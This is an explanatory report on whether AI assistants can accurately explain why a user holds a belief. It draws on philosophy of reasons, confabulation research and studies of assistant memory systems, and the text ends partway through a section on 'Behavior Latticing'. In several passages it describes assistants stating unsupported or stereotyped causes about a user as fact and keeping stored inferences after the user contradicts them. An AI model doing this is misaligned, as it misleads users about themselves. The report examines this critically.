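# How reliable are AI explanations of why people believe what they believe?

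## What it takes for an explanation of someone's belief to be true

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language using language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to continue what a user has written. People mostly ask them about the world, but sometimes ask why they themselves hold an opinion or took one job over another. The assistant then gives a reconstruction, an account of how a particular person came to hold a belief or make a choice. It does this as an observer, which here means any person or machine that has to infer someone else's reasons from outside. Philosophers and psychologists were studying such explanations decades before assistants began to give them, and they developed most of the distinctions needed to judge an assistant's answer.

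Karin, an invented user, is 44 and has used the same assistant for a year. The assistant keeps notes on past conversations. One evening she asks, "Why am I against nuclear power?" It answers, "You told me in March that nobody knows where to put the waste. You also don't trust companies to look after anything for ten thousand years. And you grew up in a family that was suspicious of nuclear power, so you picked up the view early."

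This reads as a single explanation. It contains three kinds of claim, though, and a different sort of fact settles each.

### What Karin said, what she thinks, and what made her think it

"You told me in March" is a claim about a conversation. It is true if Karin wrote the words attributed to her, or something close to them, in March, and anyone with the transcript can check. The assistant can still get this wrong if it relies on its user model (what it has stored or inferred about her, as opposed to what she has said). A stored note such as "opposes nuclear power over waste" might summarise a message in which Karin only asked how long spent fuel stays radioactive. Even an exact quotation doesn't prove that Karin believed what she wrote, since she could have been helping a neighbour with a letter.

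The remark about companies concerns Karin's reasons, meaning the considerations she takes to support her belief. It is true if she takes the unreliability of companies to count against nuclear power, even if companies are in fact reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which a well-informed and impartial judge would see as favouring an action, from motivating reasons, which the person herself takes to favour it and which guide her. An assistant can easily give a good normative reason against nuclear power that Karin has never considered.

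The part of the answer about Karin's family is a claim about causes. A cause is a factor without which the person would not hold the belief, or would hold it less firmly. This counterfactual definition compares the real Karin with a Karin who is alike in every other way but grew up in a family with no opinion on the matter. If the second Karin would be just as opposed, the family was not a cause, and the explanation is wrong even if it correctly describes how suspicious her parents were.

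Suppose that at fifteen Karin saw a film about a reactor accident, and it frightened her badly. If she had not seen it, she would be lukewarm about nuclear power today. Her parents never discussed the subject. She has not thought about the film for years and has never mentioned it to the assistant.

The counterfactual test gives a clear answer in that version of events, but real histories are more complicated. Backup causes are one of several difficulties that the philosophical literature on believing for a reason has worked through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates them with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the fifth alone would hold it up. Suppose Karin also had friends at university who campaigned against a local reactor, and that the film or the friends alone would have been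 enough to produce her belief. She would then still hold it if either one were removed, so the test, applied naively, wrongly finds that neither was a cause. The same entry reports that the philosopher Kevin McCain repairs the test by saying, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way once any redundant causes are set aside. For Karin, that means asking whether removing the film would change her belief if she had not had those friends.

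Another difficulty is that what started a belief may not be what keeps it going. According to the entry, most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they still believe it. Similarly, the film could have begun Karin's opposition to nuclear power, while conversations with her friends now sustain it. She asked why she *is* against nuclear power, and an answer about a film she saw thirty years ago might explain how her opposition began but not why it continues. A causal claim therefore has to specify the time it covers before anyone can judge whether it is true.

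### Reasons, and the history behind them

The psychologist Bertram Malle built a theory of everyday explanation around a closely related contrast. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) distinguishes two ways of explaining something a person did on purpose. A reason explanation cites what the person had in mind when deciding. A causal history explanation cites whatever produced those reasons, such as upbringing, culture, personality or unconscious motives. In the paper's example, Kim did not vote. "She thought that none of the candidates was trustworthy" gives her reason. "She is lazy" gives causal history, because Kim did not reason that she was lazy and should therefore stay at home.

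A reason explanation, unlike a causal history explanation, assumes that the person was aware of the consideration and that it made the action sensible from her point of view. This distinction is different from the more familiar one between inner and outer causes: "a project was due" mentions only the situation and is a reason, while "he is driven to achieve" describes the man and is causal history. Knobe and Malle (2002), in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, give the example of a woman who has tidied her desk. She could give her reason, that she thought it would help her study, or causal history, for example that her parents always made her keep things organised or that she is compulsively neat.

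*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) offers researchers a rewording test for sorting real explanations into these categories. The researcher states the explanation, then adds "and that was her reason for choosing to" and the action. If the result makes sense, the explanation is a reason. Adapted to Karin, "companies cannot look after waste for ten thousand years, and that is her reason for opposing nuclear power" passes. "She saw a frightening film at fifteen, and that is her reason" sounds wrong, but it would not if Karin regarded the film as good evidence of how reactors fail. The same event can therefore be a reason for one person and mere history for another, depending on the part it plays in their thinking.

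Malle's theory covers intentional action, and people don't decide to hold beliefs the way they decide to act. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, extends the theory to beliefs. In Keeling's example, someone who expects rain tomorrow can explain this by the forecast, which is her reason, or by her trust in authority figures, which is a cause and may be just as accurate an explanation. Keeling acknowledges that the studies by Malle and colleagues tested only explanations of actions. The extension looks safe for sorting the claims in an assistant's answer, since beliefs plainly have both reasons and causal histories. But findings about how often people give each type of explanation may not carry over as well.

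On the definitions used here, something can be Karin's reason for a belief without being a cause of it. Suppose engineers build a waste store that Karin accepts is safe, and she stays just as opposed as before. She took waste to support her view, but her view did not depend on it. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something *for* a reason. Most accounts require the reason to cause the belief. Others depend on whether the reason seems a good one to the believer, whether she would be disposed to give up the belief if she lost the reason, or what she would say in defence of the belief if someone asked. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists these as the main alternatives.

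The best-known test case is Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer. The lawyer believes a client is innocent of a murder because the cards say so, and later finds a complicated argument that proves it. Only faith in the cards, not the argument, could overcome the lawyer's wish to see the culprit caught. Lehrer meant the example to show that the belief can still rest on the argument. Alvin Goldman found it unconvincing because, in his view, if only the cards sustain the belief, the lawyer does not know that the client is innocent. Karin's fright at fifteen may correspond to the cards, and the waste to the complicated argument.

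When an assistant tells Karin, "You are against nuclear power because of the waste," it ordinarily conveys both that she counts waste as a reason and that her opposition depends on it. The philosopher Ward E. Jones argues that when we explain a belief by the believer's evidence, we expect her to respond to counter-evidence. The assistant is therefore predicting what Karin would do if the waste problem went away, and that prediction can be wrong even if the assistant is right about her reason.

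### Confabulation

Doctors first used the word confabulation for a symptom of memory disorders. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch described a 61-year-old man with memory damage who had been married for over thirty years and had four grown children. When asked how long he had been married, the man said about four months. When asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted. He was filling a gap in his memory with something that fitted, and he was not lying.

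Healthy people do something similar when asked about their choices and opinions, but authors disagree about how to define confabulation in these cases. Some require the account to be false. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) argues for defining it by missing evidence instead, because a person with no access to the relevant facts may still hit on the truth by accident. This report does the same, and defines a confabulation as an account, true or false, that is given as fact, without intent to deceive, and does not rest on evidence of the process it describes. We can apply this definition to a program without settling whether programs can intend things.

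The words "of the process it describes" matter because evidence that nuclear waste stays dangerous for millennia is about the waste, and doesn't show why Karin holds her view.

Bortolotti illustrates the difference with three imaginary shoppers, modelled on an experiment in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings. Each shopper takes the pair furthest to the right and explains that it was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose it because of its position, so his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she takes "why did you choose this pair?" as a request to justify her choice and isn't trying to report what led to it. Karin's question has the same double meaning. An assistant might answer it with the case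 against nuclear power or with an account of what led Karin to her belief, and the two answers can use nearly the same words.

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, goes further and argues that confabulated reasons are mostly arguments. The usual view is that people who confabulate are trying to describe the causes of an attitude and getting them wrong. Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that Moscovitch's patient mentioned adoption to defend his belief in a four-month marriage against an objection, not to explain how he came to believe it. Her other main example is Jonathan Haidt's study of moral judgement, in which people condemned a harmless act of incest between siblings and then offered reasons that the story had already ruled out. When the experimenters pointed this out, people dropped the reason, looked for another and kept the verdict. Someone who was only recounting how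 a belief arose would have no need to change the account, since showing that a reason is bad does not change how the belief arose.

That is a strong argument against the idea that people are *only* reporting on their minds, but it leaves open that they are partly doing so. Bergamaschi Ganapini allows that people may offer a justification as a psychological explanation too. Her claim that they do this because they need to look like a reliable source of information to others is more open to doubt. Keeling points to experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which people confabulated reasons on paper after the researchers had told them that nobody would read what they wrote. A habit with a social purpose could persist in private, but embarrassment in front of a listener cannot fully explain it.

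If Bergamaschi Ganapini is even partly right, "Nobody knows where to put the waste" in Karin's March message may only have been an argument she had available when the subject came up.

### True, false and merely lucky

An assistant's sentence can be true or supported by the evidence without being both. The examples below are things the assistant might state to Karin as fact, where her messages are the available evidence.

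| | Supported by the evidence at hand | Unsupported by the evidence at hand |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "You think nobody knows where to put the waste." Karin wrote this in March, and she does think it. | "A film you saw as a teenager left you afraid of reactors." It did, but she has never mentioned it. |
| **False** | "The cost is one of your main objections." She asked four times about cost overruns, without saying that the questions were for her brother's essay. | "You grew up in a family that was suspicious of nuclear power." Her parents never discussed it, and nothing she has written concerns them. |

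The sentence about cost is an honest mistake, because the evidence supported it. Both sentences in the right-hand column are confabulations, though one happens to be more accurate than anything else Karin has been told about her view.

Even if the explanation is true of Karin, it still counts as unreliable, because reliability depends on how explanations are produced, not on whether a single one is true. Suppose the assistant gives the line about the film to a hundred people of Karin's age who ask her question, and it is true of fifteen, including Karin. Her answer is identical to the eighty-five false ones, and she would have received it even if she had never seen such a film. *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining* (Michaelian 2020) similarly treats confabulated memories as the product of an unreliable process, within a debate that takes seriously the possibility of true confabulations.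 Keeling likewise holds that people's explanations of their own attitudes should be true "and not just a lucky guess".

Evidence can support an explanation to different degrees, which the table does not show. If most people of Karin's generation who oppose nuclear power had picked up their fear from a film, her age alone would be some evidence that she did too. That would justify saying that this is common among people like her. Stating it as a fact about Karin would be over-inference, which means stating something about a user that the available evidence does not support.

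### Three places for an error to enter

Karin's own report of why she opposes nuclear power is limited by what she can learn through introspection, a person's direct access to what goes on in their own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) explains that philosophers usually take introspection to reach only current or very recent states. Karin can tell by introspection that she is against nuclear power now, but not whether a film turned her against it thirty years ago. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people also lack direct access to the causes of their present attitudes, though they have it to the attitudes themselves.

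The assistant then infers Karin's reasons from her messages and from whatever its model has learned about people in general. Knobe and Malle observe that people's biggest advantage over observers is knowing their own reasons, which observers often know nothing about. The assistant therefore has to guess at what observers usually know least about.

Finally, Karin judges whether the answer is right, relying on the same view of herself that produced her message in March. She wrote about waste because it was a good argument. The assistant took the argument for a description of her mind, and when it repeats that description, she recognises it and agrees. Her agreement therefore adds almost no evidence about the cause. The friend who sat next to her in the cinema or a diary from that year could add some.

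## How well people know the causes of their own beliefs

Karin could try to explain for herself why she has opposed nuclear power for most of her life, but she may do little or no better than a program that has read her messages. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people cannot observe what causes their attitudes, and that an outsider can usually guess the causes just as well.

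### Stockings, and a teacher with an accent

Bortolotti's three imaginary shoppers are based on a survey that Nisbett and Wilson ran in a shop. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the pair at the far right to the pair at the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, often looking worried, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad.

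Nisbett and Wilson found this effect of position by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to sway people's choices with the smell of the garments. They could only guess why people chose garments at the right-hand end so often. Perhaps shoppers look along the row and wait to choose until they have seen most of it.

Another of their experiments is closer to Karin's case, because it concerns an attitude and the reasons people give for it. They showed people an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him being pleasant and enthusiastic, and half saw the same man being rigid and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent hardly differed between the two films. Most people who saw the warm version found all three attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their feelings about the man had evidently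 affected how they judged these traits. But the people who disliked him insisted that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less. Karin might likewise have turned against nuclear power first and come to distrust the companies that run reactors afterwards. She would then be sincere in giving that distrust as her reason.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause a response of that kind, using theories of cause and effect they get from their culture or from experience. For example, someone may say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He can say this without observing anything in his own mind, because he knows that people generally enjoy parties when they like the other guests, and he only has to check that his worst enemies were not in the room. Such explanations are often right, but they go wrong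 when the real cause is something nobody would think of, such as an item's position on a table.

People can also credit a plausible cause that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved the students were. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had added to the impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would have.

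Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the comparison with outsiders more closely in an experiment. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as good-looking, whether it gave her an excellent academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader judged the applicant on four qualities and then reported how the five factors had influenced each judgement. Other women, the observers, never saw the file. They answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

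The results are correlations, which run from 1 (two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls).

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports against observers' guesses | Readers' reports against the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
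| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports about intelligence were almost perfectly accurate, but so were the observers' guesses (0.98), because everyone knows that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. For the other three judgements, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

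### What the stocking case can show

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote that perhaps no work in recent consciousness research had been cited more than the original article, yet no experimental programme was continuing it. They approached the article through their research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose.

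Nisbett and Wilson pointed out several weaknesses in their own experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected them for fear of looking foolish. The experiments also showed only that whatever access people have was not enough to produce accurate answers seconds or minutes later, not that people are never accurate.

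The shopping experiment also can't show which shoppers were wrong about themselves. The four-to-one ratio describes all 52 people together, and some of them would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had no effect, so any one shopper's denial may have been true. The experiment with Bellows has a similar weakness. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five factors, and those averages combine a reader who knew that the spilled coffee had put her off with a reader who found it endearing. Critics who reanalysed these data found clear evidence that the women had some access to what had influenced them.

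John Adair and Barry Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective. They thought demand characteristics, the cues that tell people what an experimenter expects of them, could account for Nisbett and Wilson's results. They also argued that the similarity between observers' and participants' explanations doesn't clearly show whether participants have direct access to the causes. This seems right, at least when both groups are accurate. If a man stubs his toe and shouts, he and a bystander will give the same explanation, but he may not have had to infer it as the bystander did. Their agreement is harder to explain this way when both groups make the same mistakes.

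Another objection, from a commentary published with *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014), is that the shoppers judging the stockings were introspecting in "degraded conditions". The pairs were identical, so the shoppers had no reason to prefer one and nothing to find by introspecting. A fair test would need a person who has a reason and an experimenter who knows what it is. The commentator doubted that anyone could set this up, and compared the usual experiments to looking under a lamppost for a watch lost in the middle of the street.

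The most recent objection, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), published in the journal *Philosophy*, goes further. It argues that introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, and that sceptics have mistakenly tested it on the causes of that process. A shopper could be fully aware of comparing the stockings, leaning towards one pair and settling on it, without knowing that the pair's position made her lean that way. On this view, her ignorance of that cause is not a failure of introspection. The article also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning and with retrospection, which is looking back on a decision after making it.

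If this is right, the stocking case does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. But this defence is little help to someone in Karin's position because, on this view, introspection does not cover causes. She would still have to infer why she came to oppose nuclear power, and the stocking and accent cases show how such inferences can go wrong.

### A hundred choices between homes

The commentator's fair test is possible, at least for one kind of choice. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby. People had to wait seven seconds before answering. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would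 have to report on it afterwards.

The method works because the attributes change from one pair to the next. If someone keeps choosing the bigger home even when its kitchen is worse, size must count for more with them than kitchens do. Morris and colleagues put this in terms of weights, numbers that express how much each attribute matters to a person. Take someone with a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen, and suppose that home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives:

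- Home A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.415
- Home B: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.405

Home A scores slightly higher. But many people simplify the sum. Some look only at the attribute they care about most, which here would also favour A. Some count every attribute they care about equally, which would favour B by 1.2 to 0.7. Others consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much, which would give A the full 0.75 for size and B the full 0.20 for its kitchen. A person could use none of these shortcuts, one of them, or a combination, which makes six possible methods. The researchers fitted models of all six to each person's choices to find the method and weights that best explained those choices.

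Only about 40 per cent of people used the full sum. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, so they may have marked people wrong for correctly describing a different method.

After the 100 choices, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. In the first study, the average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80. In a second study, which generated a new set of homes for each person, it was 0.86. A third study used real films, which people judged on qualities such as plot and dialogue, knowing they would have to watch the trailer of one they chose. The average correlation in that study was 0.57.

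Some of this success was easy, because about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it to get a perfect score. But everyone else still averaged 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

The results surprised decision scientists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 of them, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three people. Senior faculty were furthest off, predicting 0.32.

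People were worse at describing their method. In the two home studies, 35 and 36 per cent got it exactly right, and with films 47 per cent did. Random guessing would have been right one time in six. Here the experts' average prediction, 36 per cent, was nearly right for homes.

The researchers then repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, under conditions much more favourable to the outsiders. They paired each new participant with someone from the first or third study, showed them all of that person's choices, and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the weights and method. The people who had made the choices had received no such bonus. The observers' average correlation was still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely than the observers to identify the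 right method.

This is strong evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about such things than an observer does. But the extra knowledge might not come from introspection. Someone could remember that she has always hated small homes and infer that size affected her choice. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers similar to the chooser in age and background did no better than other observers.

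But the experiment leaves the other half of the 1977 argument largely untested. Morris and colleagues asked only about features that were printed and labeled in the table, and that people expect to care about in a home. Participants did not have to report on the order in which the two homes appeared, which is the nearest equivalent to a stocking's place in the row. People can evidently tell how heavily they weighed the considerations in front of them, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would notice an influence nobody had listed.

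### The assistant as observer

An assistant explaining a user's choice or opinion is in the position of the paid observers, usually with less to go on. The observers had a hundred choices, all of the same kind, with the attributes varied on purpose and the nine candidates listed for them. Karin's assistant has whatever she happened to write in a year, most of it about other things, and no list that includes a film she saw at fifteen. A language model may well draw better inferences from the same evidence than a member of the public working for a small bonus. But the choosers' advantage came from something that the choices did not reveal, and more skilful reading of the choices can only go so far towards replacing it. (The fitted weights could also serve to mark an AI's account of how someone chose.)

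A study of AI writing help indicates that people do not always have that advantage. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an assistant to offer to draft an email. They wrote 16 situations covering every combination of four factors: whether the email was urgent, whether it was hard to write, whether the sender was more or less important, and whether the situation was routine or novel. Fifty people who handled email at work each saw 15 pairs of situations and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have the help. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

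People ranked urgency first, but its correlation with how often they wanted help was about zero, while that of effort was 0.597. Weighting the four factors according to what people had said predicted individual choices correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent when all four were weighted equally and 61.3 per cent when the weights were taken from the choices themselves.

People ranked urgency and effort almost level, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, so Lai and colleagues go too far in calling this a complete inversion of people's preferences. Urgency could also have influenced individuals even though its average effect was zero, by drawing some people towards help and putting others off. People did want help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent novel ones, though that difference was not statistically reliable.

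The study also reports that people mentioned urgency, the respectable reason, in 20 per cent of the explanations they gave right after a choice and in 66 per cent of their answers at the end. Most of that increase is due to the later answers being longer, with 2.8 themes each compared with about one in the earlier explanations. As a share of all the themes people mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20 per cent to about 24.

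People nonetheless ranked first a factor that made no difference across the whole group. Their ranking is a good example of a plausible theory, since a deadline sounds like a better reason to ask for help than finding writing tiresome. The design may also explain why these people did worse than the ones choosing homes. The situations were short narratives that deliberately left the four factors unlabelled, and Morris and colleagues had warned that people might be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody spells it out, which is the case for nearly everything that shapes a political opinion.

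### Beliefs that took years to form

In all of these experiments, people explained something they had done that same day, often within minutes. Nisbett and Wilson thought that delay probably did more than anything else to make such explanations inaccurate. Someone who has just chosen a pair of stockings knows which pairs were on the table. Years later, she may have forgotten some of them and may "remember" things that were never there. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as more time passed.

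Opinions pose an additional difficulty because people often don't notice them changing. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay typically moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what their opinion had been a week earlier, before the essay, people in a comparison group remembered easily, but the essay writers said they had always held their current view.

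Goethals and Reckman (1973) produced a more dramatic version, which Nisbett and Wilson also recount. High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the experimenters put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing, and added to each group a fourth student who was secretly working for them and had prepared arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up against it, and those who had opposed it became considerably less opposed. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and reminded them that they had the forms and would check.

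Students who had not been through the discussion recalled their answers accurately. The former supporters of busing remembered having been against it, and remembered being more opposed than the original opponents remembered being. None of them said the discussion had changed their mind. Many thought it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already believed.

Both experiments are old, and a single persuasive discussion is not much like the slow formation of a political outlook. But a slow change is probably no easier to notice. A student who thinks he has always opposed busing will not look for what turned him against it, and if someone asks why he opposes it, he will give another explanation. Suppose Karin mildly favoured nuclear power at fourteen. If her memory works like the students', she now thinks she was always against it and doesn't consider the film as a possible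 cause.

She may also have forgotten where her ideas came from. Psychologists call the ability to work this out source monitoring. Karin could know that spent fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years but not whether she learned it from a newspaper, a teacher or the friends who campaigned against the reactor. If she learned it from the friends, the argument she gives today results from their influence, and she can't recognise that it does.

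Everyday experience doesn't correct Karin either. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames the stress in his life. He can always find some stress to blame, and if he sleeps well in the most stressful week of the year, he can decide that he must have been exhausted. An explanation of a long-held belief is even harder to refute, because nobody can check what Karin would believe now if she hadn't seen the film as an adolescent.

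### When to rely on a person's own account

What people say is very good evidence of what they now think and which considerations they take to support it. It is also fairly good evidence of how they weighed considerations explicitly presented to them a short while ago, if the results for homes and films carry over to opinions, which none of these studies tested. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be right when the real cause was easy to bring to mind, looked like a cause, and had few plausible rivals. They thought university admissions officers would describe their decisions reasonably well, since the rules list what should count. People also know private facts that an observer could only guess at, such as what they were paying attention to, what they intended, or that they hate being slapped on the back by strangers.

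People's accounts of their own beliefs are poor evidence about influences that seem irrelevant or too small to matter, such as the order in which they saw the options. They are also poor evidence about the influence of other people's presence. The psychologists Latané and Darley repeatedly found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but however they asked the question, people said the others had made no difference. These accounts are even worse evidence about changes that took place years ago.

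How sure a person feels is little help in telling these cases apart. In the study by Morris and colleagues, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict who would do well. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports that people can be very sure of made-up explanations when they had little basis for the decision. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people feel certain when a few memorable and plausible causes are available, whether or not any of them had an effect. Karin's explanation about nuclear waste would count as memorable and plausible.

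One thing an assistant could know better than Karin is what she used to think. Goethals and Reckman could correct their students because they had kept the forms. If Karin wrote to the assistant a year ago that she was undecided about nuclear power, and says today that she has always been against it, the old message is better evidence of what she thought then than her memory is. A note that the assistant made about her at the time is much weaker evidence than the message itself, which has a date and her own words.

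## How an assistant builds an account of a user's thinking

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. When Karin asks why she is against nuclear power, the assistant's software puts her question and some material about her into a text, and the model continues that text. The answer can draw only on this material and on what the model learned in training about people in general.

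### What the model has to work with

In the simplest design, which many products use, the software puts everything it has stored about the user into the text the model reads, as a list of short statements, along with the new question. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants should forget what they have stored, describes this design. Other designs select only what seems relevant. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, lists the possible sources: past chats, saved memories, instructions the user has written, files, and connected apps such as Gmail.

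Choosing messages by relevance probably favours the user's arguments for a belief over clues to what caused it. A message about nuclear waste is relevant to Karin's question. If she had once mentioned that she can't sit through disaster films, the software would be unlikely to include that remark, although it would be the best available clue to what happened when she was fifteen.

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes that it wrote during conversations, mostly when the user gave a strong cue. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in 2025 that builds a picture of each user from their past chats, and rebuilt the whole memory system around that process in 2026. The system can now change a note that someone is going to Singapore in July into a note that they went. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory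 With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026. These figures measure how well ChatGPT uses what people have told it, and an assistant with perfect recall could still be wrong about why Karin opposes nuclear power, because she has never told it why.

### From messages to notes

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps. The system first extracts facts that the user stated (memory), then draws conclusions that the user never stated (inference). In one example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions that she woke up with a fever again, and says she can still send some work for a client that night. From these facts, the system infers with 78 per cent confidence that she may feel under pressure to work while ill, though she might equally be enjoying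 the project.

In practice, the first step already involves some guessing. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had saved about real people, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The users had asked for only 4 per cent of the notes. About half of the notes described something psychological, such as a wish, an intention or a fear. A language model compared each note with the user's history and classified 77 per cent as stating or paraphrasing something in it, 14 per cent as following logically from it, and 9 per cent as having weak support or none. Some of that 9 per cent may have had support in files that users had uploaded, which the language model couldn't see.

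One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is a sensible guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. An assistant could likewise turn Karin's questions for her brother's essay into a note about her own opinions.

A note can also lose its source. When OpenAI launched the feature, it told users in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". ChatGPT now lists sources under some of its answers, but OpenAI warns that they "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Without the original message, nobody can tell whether a note about Karin's view records something she said or something the assistant suggested and she didn't dispute.

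Memory systems can mix up the two sides of a conversation. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, gave three commercial systems invented conversations in which a user voices a misconception. Their analysis suggests that the systems tend to save what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. In an experiment, they relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that one system would take in both sides. It then typically recorded the misconception and the correction as a single, conflicted view held by the user. If the assistant was the first to tell Karin that no company can look after anything for ten thousand years, a system like that could record the argument as hers.

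### From notes to conclusions

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) sorts the claims assistants make about users into four kinds. A grounded claim restates what the user said, and a reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. A stereotyped claim relies on what is typical of a group instead of evidence about the user, and a fabricated claim has no basis. The paper counts the last two as over-inference.

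The assistant's unsupported claim about Karin's family may be a stereotype of this kind. The model will have learned from its training text that people often share their parents' politics, and it could have used this pattern in place of information about her family. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that has to describe a software engineer's home and makes it a modern, functional flat.

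How careful a model is depends on what it has to write. Sun and colleagues gave models three facts about a person. The models rarely claimed more than the facts supported when they had to list what followed from them and give evidence for each item. They did so much more often when they had to write a letter of recommendation or describe the person's home. A letter of recommendation has to mention achievements, so the models made some up. The question "Why am I against nuclear power?" probably has a similar effect, because it asks for a cause and a list of known facts would not seem to answer it. Some systems are also designed with blanks for the model to fill. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a user profile that starts as a form with empty categories, which a model fills in as conversations go on.

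Once an assistant has stored an inference about a user, it may keep it even after the user contradicts it. Sun and colleagues ran a small trial with eight rounds of conversation, and no model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept the note "urban professional lifestyle" for a person who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The trial covered only two invented people, and the researchers instructed the models to keep earlier entries, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Updating a note about Singapore once July has passed is much easier, because the date alone shows that the note is out of date.

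### Behavior latticing

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to work out why people do what they do, and includes the instructions given to the model at each step. First, a model uses chat logs or screenshots of someone's computer to write observations about what the person did. It then groups the observations from one chat or one day and writes an "insight" for each group, a claim about the person's motives. One observation can support several insights. Finally, the model groups insights from different chats or days and writes new insights about those groups.

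Their running example is Amy, a researcher who uses ChatGPT to work on a paper.

| Layer | What the system writes | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Amy asked for a more theoretical rewrite, then went back to small edits because the text was "too pretentious". | Her messages |
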